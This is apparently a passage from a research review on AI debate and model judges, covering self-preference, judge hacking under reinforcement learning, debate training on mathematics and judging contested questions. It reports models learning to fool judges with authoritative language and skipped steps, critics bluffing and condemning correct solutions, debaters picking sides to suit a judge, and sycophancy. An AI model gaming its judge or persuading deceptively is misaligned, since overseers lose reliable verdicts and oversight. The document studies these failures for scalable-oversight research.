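Companies train their models to have a certain character, meaning a set of dispositions and values. In the blog post *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg asked whether this training affects a model's verdicts. Models trained to have different characters gave the same stories different scores. The judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Being from the same family as a story's author did not help a judge recognise the author's character.

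A judge's character therefore mainly affected the standard it applied to everyone's work, and had a much smaller effect on favouritism towards similar authors. Stories have no correct score, so the experiment could not show that any character made a judge less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that a belief written into the prompt could change a judge's verdicts on factual questions. A company's character training is harder for an experimenter to see or remove than a prompt.

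Garg thinks this creates a dilemma for oversight. Other research suggests that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model can, which makes a closely related model attractive as a monitor. But that model may also share the values and blind spots of the model it monitors.

### How these biases affect a debate

The experiments on self-preference used separate answers, stories or consultations, and some of their results should apply to debate better than others. In many debate experiments, copies of one model argue both sides, so a judge's bias toward that model's style applies to both speeches and cancels out. Consultancy has no second speech to cancel it. A judge from the consultant's model family might accept both right and wrong answers too readily, which would lower its score when half the consultants are wrong. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy could therefore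 come from cancelling self-preference rather than exposing errors. Using judges from several unrelated model families would test this.

Debate does not cancel out mistakes that the judge and debaters share. If all three learned the same falsehood in training, the side defending it will sound right to the judge, and the honest debater may not know which claim to attack. Kenton and colleagues attribute Gemini 1.5 Pro's poor results as a judge of its own copies to the lack of any gap in ability between judge and debaters, but shared errors may also have contributed.

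Debates between different models are more exposed to self-preference. If only one debater comes from the judge's family, self-preference helps that debater whether or not its answer is correct. Swapping positions doesn't remove this advantage, so the experimenter must also swap the answers that the two models defend. A full test would run each question four times, once for each combination of position and assigned answer.

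### Comparing model judges with people

People and models share several of these biases. The human judges of detective stories in Liu and colleagues' study leaned towards the side that argued at greater length, though not by a statistically significant amount. People also show something like self-preference. *Verdicts on Reddit's Popular AITA Forum Shaped by…* (Herd, 2026) describes a University of Maryland analysis of 126,000 comments on a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters were more likely to side with someone who shared their age or gender. This is not necessarily a mistake, since shared experience may have helped them understand the situation better, and the same applies to a model that prefers answers from related models.

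A model's biases tend to be more regular than a person's. Dover and Lerman compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by AI systems with those of about a thousand people, on matters such as how much to lend a small business owner. According to GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), the models' biases could be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger, and different models often judged the same person differently. Across many human judges, many individual quirks cancel out, but repeated runs of one model largely share the same quirks, so a debater that finds one can use it every time.

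This regularity also makes some biases easier to correct in a model. An experimenter can show a model every debate in both orders, which does not work with a single human judge, who would remember the first reading. Removing a label takes one line of code, and the model cannot look up the author. With enough of a model's scores, the experimenter can also easily adjust for how high it tends to score.

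Instructions to the judge have worked less well. Liao and colleagues found that prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably make judges more consistent about rules, although further training and clearer rules did help. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain its reasoning sometimes slightly increased self-preference. They had more success when the judge compared two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and a majority vote decided the result. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though the reduction was about 70% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% in the other three.

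## How training debaters to win affects the judge's errors

Most of the experiments so far tested judges on arguments from debaters that had not been trained to persuade them. Using a judge's verdicts as a training reward changes the arguments debaters make, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary arguments can be a poor predictor of its accuracy at the end of training.

### How a small weakness grows

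In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 wrong answers. Ten of them share a feature that fools it 90% of the time, and it accepts 2% of the others, so it accepts about 29 in total, or 3%. Answers with the feature earn a reward 45 times as often as the other wrong answers, so training makes the model produce more of them. Once 600 of every 1,000 wrong answers have the feature, the judge accepts about 548, even though its error rate on each kind of answer hasn't changed. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

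A weakness spreads only if the model stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the relevant quantity exposure:

**exposure = how often the model produces a flaw × how often the judge accepts it**

If a model writes 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 25% of the time is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. A flaw that appears in only 0.3% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, so the first flaw should spread sooner.

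Lyu and colleagues planted 14 known kinds of empty answer in a small model's training data and then trained the model against seven judges. The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. A judge's ordinary accuracy was an even worse guide to exploitation. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. These judges were exploited even though they could compare each answer with the correct one.

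All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where an accepted fake answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it had a large effect on the model. This is a bad sign for oversight, which matters most on hard problems. But the flaws were so rare in the original model that they probably would not have spread in runs of this length if the researchers had not planted them.

### Training against a judge with no opponent

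Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the correct answers when no flaws are planted. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou calls this self-play, although there was no opposing debater. With the model's usual reasoning turned off to keep its accuracy low, training raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

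A judge can overstate a model's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers. If a is the model's accuracy, then

approval rate − a = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers accepted − a × share of right answers rejected

The gap can never exceed 1 − a. If a model is right 20% of the time, the gap can be at most 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of about 74 points. When the model could reason normally and was right 84% of the time, the gap was about 9 points.

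The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 92% afterwards, so a jury that included judges from other model families would not have been a complete defence.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first worked much better. When a prompt told the judge to recompute the answer before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. It could solve 93% of these problems, so seeing the proposed answer had evidently misled it. Zhou then used a strict version of this check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the proposed answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. The check also depends on a judge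 that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first made the weakest judge slightly easier to fool, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The check is therefore least useful for the questions debate is meant for, which the judge cannot solve.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern when the judge was a separate model that did not change during training. Wang paired two small models with various judges in 12 combinations. The judge's approval rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge was the obstacle for that model. The smaller model made no detectable progress even when rewarded for correct answers.

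### The first gains from debate training

An opponent might stop this drift by pointing out the errors the judge would otherwise reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain from training models to debate. They trained Llama-3-8B to argue about stories the judge could not read. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, and rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side.

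The judge was 4 points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with the same model before training. Consultants trained to persuade the judge became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants quoted less. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of what they quoted repeated their first. What the debaters learned worked almost equally well on a different judge, GPT-4o, and their win rates before the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so part of what they learned was apparently how to persuade one particular judge.

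The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who had not seen each other's cases, and 77% with two debaters. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge evidence for both answers, and exposing an opponent's mistakes seems to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the advantage may come from training, because a baseless claim is easier to spot next to a well-supported one and so is rewarded less.

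### Debate training on mathematics

The 2024 experiment assigned each debater an answer, so it could show that debates became more informative but not that a model learned to give better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether debate training improves a model's answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. Kenton also led the 2024 study of weak judges and strong debaters.

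The model in training was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress.

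They compared three kinds of training:

- **One player:** the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate:** a second copy of the model criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **True rewards:** the answer key replaces the judge, which gives a rough ceiling on what training could achieve.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same underlying model, and each role could reason privately before writing what the judge saw.

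To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A score of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. The table uses invented figures to show why this score can be more informative than accuracy when most answers are correct. In both rows, 75 of 100 answers are correct.

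| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 68 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 88% | 0.69 |
| After hacking | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 79% | 0.34 |

The second judge accepts four times as many wrong answers, yet its accuracy falls by only 9 points. Its MCC halves.

In one-player training, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with one player, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true rewards. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between one-player training and true rewards:

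(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a rough figure, based on three one-player runs, four debate runs and one run with true rewards. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of Kenton and colleagues' range, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than one-player training's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats related answers as independent.

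Keeping accuracy from falling is the more useful result. To get 72.6% from one-player training, a developer would have to stop at the right moment. Without an answer key, the developer could not identify that moment, because the reward would still be rising.

Transcripts suggest what went wrong without an opponent. The solver learned to use authoritative language and to skip steps it had not justified. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, the solver still took shortcuts but showed less of this behaviour, and the judge kept checking the solution step by step.

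Skill at fooling the judge also generalised more easily than skill at mathematics, since rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable error on many questions, whereas solving each problem takes more specific skills. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a trick that works on many others.

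Showing the judge two solutions did not replace criticism. Hacking began sooner when the judge picked the better of two attempts by the same model than when it assessed one attempt at a time. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction with or without a critic, and the model reached roughly its usual peak. However, prompting a model to deceive creates only mild misalignment, and a deeply trained tendency to deceive might be harder to correct.

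### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Hacking occurred sooner with this judge. Debate slowed the hacking, and an extra round in which the solver replied to the critic slowed it further. With the extra round, the model came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round had made no difference with the normal judge.

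This supports the idea that debate can make up for a judge's lack of ability. But critics in front of the weakened judge often bluffed and accused solvers of mistakes they had not made, and solvers replied with emphatic and accusatory language. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when the debate included a reply.

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the model in training. Wang questions whether the gap between judge and policy matters more than the judge's quality. In Wang's experiments, a judge about six times the size of its model was hacked 3.5 times sooner than a better judge about five times the size of its model. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were also less badly fooled by the end. But Wang tested too few combinations of judge and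 model to separate the two explanations statistically, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiments hardly test the weaker judges that worry Kenton and colleagues.

### Why the critics needed word limits

Adding a critic lets a second player exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, since a solver that loses whatever it writes gets no information about which answers are correct.

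The researchers responded with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. All three limits gave similar results. However, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error, the kind a weak judge most needs help with. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training would probably lead to judge hacking by default.

Critics learned to be one-sided despite the limits. Some prompts told them to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end they rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems and used emphatic formatting.

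Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. But they admit that the critics in their transcripts fell short of this ideal, and they plan to look for rules that restrict tricks without restricting good objections.

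A further experiment suggests that the judge, more than the critic, limits what debate can achieve. The researchers held the solver fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them, or that the judge's first impression was too hard to change.

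### When the solver improves and the judge gets worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained two debaters, a solver and a critic, on competition mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than in training without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

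A model can still learn from a judge's verdicts after the judge's accuracy has fallen sharply. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the critic later lowers these rates to 20% and 5%. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 35% and its MCC from 0.66 to 0.16. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions. In one-player hacking, by contrast, some wrong answers receive as much reward as correct ones, or more. A falling MCC is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model is learning the wrong thing. In either case, anyone who relied on the verdicts themselves would be badly misled.

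Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two studies to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why it had to be handicapped by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their own model worked on harder problems, had more room to improve and had a strict limit on its critiques.

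Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. These features cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' main debates had both and the judge remained reliable. The word limits in those debates seem a likely reason, given what happened without them. However, the two studies also used different models, problems and training methods, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single random seed. An experiment that changed only the length of the critiques would be more informative than comparing the two studies.

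### Whether the critic has to learn

The zero-sum theory of debate suggests that a critic should improve along with the solver, since otherwise the solver could learn to defeat it. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. It generated many solutions and critiques for each problem and selected those that did best with the judge. Selecting from a larger pool imitates more training.

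On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, as expected from judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply from the solver raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal mathematical proofs, adding the solver's reply lowered accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques had no detectable effect on accuracy in any of these areas.

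Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from some preliminary runs, in which training against a fixed critic did no better than one-player training. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training can teach it to write something it would almost never have written at first, so a fixed critic might work under selection but fail under training. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 problems in its main experiments, and says that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has begun to get past a fixed one.

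Random judge errors are also a concern in theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) presents a formal analysis in which noise in the judge's feedback, or a slightly wrong model of the problem, can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, expected random errors to average out during training. The analysis also finds that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones. The mathematics experiment shows that some noise is tolerable in practice, at least when each reward is based on eight votes.

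## Judging contested questions without ground truth

Kenton and colleagues could detect judge hacking only because they had an answer key for their mathematics problems. Many questions people want help with have no answer key, such as where a pandemic began, how a court should read an ambiguous statute, and whether a promise outweighs a professional duty. Informed people disagree about these contested questions, so judges are likely to bring strong prior beliefs to them. Nobody can score the verdicts to measure the harm those beliefs do.

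### What a correct verdict would mean

| Kind of question | Example | What makes a verdict correct | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | Did a virus escape from a laboratory? | It matches what happened | If decisive evidence turns up |
| Forecast | Will a country's emissions fall by a tenth in five years? | Its probabilities hold up over many forecasts | After the deadlines pass |
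| Hard legal or interpretive question | Does an old statute cover a new technology? | It follows from the best reading of the law | Perhaps never |
| Value question | Should a doctor pay for a patient's operation? | This depends on whether moral questions have true answers | Never by observation alone |

Some disputed factual claims already have known answers that judges can be scored against, such as the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment*. Forecasts can be scored later, but a single outcome doesn't show whether the judge assessed the evidence well. A judge who gives a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen may have weighed the evidence perfectly.

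A court's ruling in a hard legal case only records which view won more votes, so it isn't ground truth. If an appeal court splits two to one, the dissenting judge is as qualified as the other two. Value questions are harder still, since philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true. A developer could avoid that dispute by aiming for the verdict the person asking would reach after hearing the best arguments on both sides, but there is no record of that verdict to check against either.

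A question may also have several acceptable answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that a model judge chosen using common validation methods performed 34% worse than one chosen using a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

### Two judges who lean opposite ways

Suppose Dana and Eli judge the same 100 disputes about whether a regulation achieved its aim. Dana sides with the regulation's supporters 70 times, and Eli sides with its opponents 70 times. They agree on 60 disputes, giving 30 to each side. In the other 40, Dana favours the supporters and Eli favours the opponents. The verdicts are compatible with very different truths:

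| Where the supporters are really right | Dana's accuracy | Eli's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In the 70 disputes where Dana sided with them | 100% | 60% |
| In the 30 disputes where Eli sided with them | 60% | 100% |
| In the 30 where both judges sided with them, and half of the 40 they split on | 80% | 80% |
| In the 30 where both judges sided against them, and half of the 40 they split on | 20% | 20% |

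Dana may be biased, or may know that most of these regulations worked. The same goes for Eli. A 70% lean is evidence of bias only if we know that the true answers are more evenly split.

Calibration is also hard to assess without ground truth, because it depends on how often the judge is right. If Dana reports 80% confidence in every verdict, she is underconfident if she is always right, calibrated if she is right 80% of the time, and overconfident if she is right 60% of the time.

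Measuring how accuracy changes after a debate doesn't help either. Suppose debates persuade Eli to join Dana in siding with the supporters in 20 of the 40 disputes that divide the two judges. Eli's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80% if Dana was right all along, but fallen from 100% to 80% if Eli was. An experimenter who thinks like Dana will therefore report that debate works, while one who thinks like Eli will report that it misleads people. If either of them then trains debaters on the verdicts of the judge they trust, they won't be able to tell from an accuracy curve whether the debaters are learning to exploit a bias.

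In each of the 40 split disputes, one judge must be wrong, so the judges' average accuracy can't exceed 80%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into an automatic test. Using only how often two judges chose each answer, the test checks whether any possible answer key would make both judges at least as accurate as the user requires. If none would, at least one judge falls short. In an example with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, the test showed that GPT-4 and a panel of human graders could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of answer. The test can't identify the worse judge, and it can't detect a problem when the judges agree.

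People usually find agreement among judges reassuring, but it doesn't show that they are right. If a third judge sided with Dana on every dispute, Dana's view would have a majority, but both judges might have learned it from the same newspaper.

### What rater-error models can recover

Statisticians have a standard method for estimating judges' accuracy without an answer key. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 for inferring patients' true responses from conflicting recorded answers, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse for combining the labels of many paid raters. Its main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know the true answer, learning that one judge was wrong doesn't help us predict whether another was. Under this assumption, judges' verdicts are correlated only because they depend on the same true answer.

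For yes-or-no questions, let θ be the share of claims that are true. Let J be a judge's discrimination, meaning how much more often the judge says yes to a true claim than to a false one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The covariance of two judges' verdicts measures how much more often they both say yes than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Under conditional independence,

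covariance of judges 1 and 2 = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

With three judges, there are three such covariances. Suppose they are 0.12 for judges 1 and 2, 0.08 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.06 for judges 2 and 3. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third removes the other judges:

θ(1 − θ) × J₁² = 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06 = 0.16

If half the claims are true, θ(1 − θ) is 0.25, so J₁ is 0.8. The method doesn't have to assume θ, because θ can be determined from the three-way pattern of verdicts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the general result that three judges are enough under these conditions and that two generally are not. For example, the covariance between Dana's and Eli's verdicts is 0.09, and all four rows of the table above fit the equation exactly, so two judges are too few to tell which row is correct.

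The method also relies on the assumption that every judge does better than chance. Without it, the method couldn't rule out the table's last row, where both judges are usually wrong. The assumption is reasonable for doctors reading X-rays but less safe on a subject where most people believe something false.

### When judges share their mistakes

Conditional independence is most doubtful on contested questions, because judges who share a prior belief tend to make the same mistakes. Imagine one independent judge who is right 80% of the time and two others who always give the same verdict as each other and are right 60% of the time. Half the claims are true, and each judge is equally accurate on true and false ones. The three-judge method gives these estimates:

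| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 80% | 56% |
| Each of the two who always agree | 60% | 100% |

The method assumes that judges agree only because they are tracking the truth, so it rates the pair as perfect because they make the same errors, and it rates the best judge lower for disagreeing with them.

Language models share many mistakes. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share characteristics or are more accurate, so using better judges may make the problem worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information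 as two independent judges.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same drawback. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested a rater-error model that ignored the correlation between repeated judgments. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

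Adding the correlations to the model can leave more unknowns than the data can determine. Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent proportions. The basic model already has seven unknowns: the share of true claims, and each judge's accuracy on true claims and on false ones. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) found that the data no longer gave a unique answer once they added a term for dependence between veterinary tests that work on the same biological principle. Adding judges provides more patterns, but also more pairs of judges that might share errors.

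*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every value of θ from 0 to 1, however many judges there are. This is because the verdicts can't rule out that the judges could be responding to something unrelated to the truth, such as how respectable a claim sounds, and so producing the same mixture of verdicts for true claims as for false ones.

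Outside information about the judges' accuracy can limit the range of possible values for the share of claims that are true. Suppose a panel accepts 60% of claims, and separate checks have established that it accepts at least 80% of true claims and rejects at least 80% of false ones. The bounds that Chen and colleagues derive then put the share of true claims between 50% and 75%, with no assumption about independence. This helps someone auditing a large set of verdicts, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

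The independence model is still useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* simulated medical tests and found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as infallible. People make a similar mistake when they score a model judge against a single human's opinion.

### Debates about moral dilemmas

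In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions with no answer key, a year before their study of unfamiliar technologies. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

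To measure the debaters' prior beliefs, the researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. This filtering makes the measured beliefs more credible but removes the dilemmas the models found hardest. Some of the remaining questions are barely contested, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have.

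Before a debate, the researchers told a model about a judge whose character they had designed to clash with its belief, and the model then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution heard that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models chose to argue against their own belief far more often when given such a description than when told nothing about the judge (p < .0001). Claude and Gemini did so more in consultancy than in debate, and the two OpenAI models did so more in debate. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned character and had instructions to be objective. A debater that can choose its side may therefore argue for whatever it expects the judge to believe, and without an answer key its wins would look like the result of good arguments.

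Each model argued both sides of every question in the comparison of debaters. When both debaters wrote simultaneously, o3 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in 61% of debates, GPT-4o in 69% and Gemini in 80%. All four models were more persuasive when defending the side that matched their priors. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge often shared the debaters' beliefs. The researchers didn't measure the judge's views beforehand, but they counted how often it chose the same side of a question across different debates. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave its favoured side an average of 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on each question. A judge choosing at random would score about 58% on this measure. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the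 debaters hold similar conventional views about bribery and broken promises, a sincere debater will usually argue for the side the judge already prefers.

The researchers' other results fit this explanation. They asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that each debater had written for and against its own belief. It rated the insincere arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Sincere arguments thus won more debates despite being rated lower for quality, as one would expect if the judge was voting for conclusions it favored. This isn't proof, because different models judged the debates and rated the arguments. A better test would compare sincere and insincere arguments on questions where the judge's measured belief differs from the debater's.

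Carro and colleagues also ran sequential debates, in which the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument in each round. The second speaker won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six model pairings. The researchers call this a bias in the judge, but the second speaker may have had the better case, since it had an extra chance to reply and nobody could answer its final statement. Without known answers, an experimenter can't check whether those extra wins made the verdicts less accurate, so it is sensible to prevent the problem by having both debaters write at the same time.

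### Model judges in split appeal cases

Legal disputes fall between questions of fact and questions of value, because they have no agreed answer but do have rules about what counts as a good argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied 15 real appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

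Four models of varying skill wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates, each up to 300 words long. In each trial, a model judge read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and decided the case. The researchers tested 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, in 24,000 trials.

The measure of a judge's persuadability was how far two advocates' win rates departed from 50%. Advocates were assigned parties at random, so a judge who ignored their arguments would, in the long run, let each win half the time. Averaged across pairs, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won 63% to over 90% of the time.

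The averages slightly overstate the effect because the measure counts a chance lead for either advocate as persuadability. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge choosing at random would appear to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. Every configuration still showed a statistically significant effect.

Two follow-up tests show that a low score can mean different things. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had the model decide the case without arguments, then showed it one argument for the side it had ruled against.

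| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict more than half the time when the order changed, even though its win rates make it look like the most independent judge. Suttle and Lillis conclude that some small models aren't swayed by skilled advocates because they can't tell good arguments from bad ones, while the large models often have a view of their own.

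If each case has one right answer, the order test also gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. When the two orders produce different verdicts, one of them is wrong, so at least 29% of GPT-5-nano's verdicts in that test were mistaken. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the minimum is about 6%, but its true error rate could be much higher because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

The one-sided test revealed a weakness in the Claude models that debate may reduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when a user presented the same argument in reply to the model's earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, and note that a judge facing two opposing advocates has no single user to please.

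### How persuadable a judge should be

Suttle told The Irish Times (*AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*) that a judge must be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties, but should not be swayed by an especially skilled advocate. He and Lillis don't think there is a correct level of persuadability. Their measure can't distinguish an advocate who wins by finding a better legal point from one who wins by writing more smoothly.

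They tried to separate them by giving some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. In all eight contests between two copies of the same advocate, the copy with the summary won more often, between 51% and 68% of the time. Legal content therefore made some difference. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, little better than chance, so human opinion gave no firm standard of quality. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o as low as the model judges did.

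Even a judge who responds only to content will make mistakes if the weaker advocate leaves out decisive points. If each case has a right side, random assignment puts the stronger advocate on it half the time. If that advocate wins 60% of cases, at least 10% of all verdicts must be wrong. When either outcome is defensible, the verdict isn't a mistake, but it still depends on which side could get the better advocate. This is the researchers' main worry about access to justice.

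The usual form of AI debate reduces this problem by having copies of one model argue both sides. The judge's response to the arguments themselves still matters. A judge who ignored them would not be swayed by rhetoric but would keep every mistaken prior belief, so making judges less persuadable is a poor goal by itself. It would be better to measure how often the verdict changes because of factors that should have no effect, such as the order of the arguments, padding or the author's name.

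### Borrowing an error rate from answerable questions

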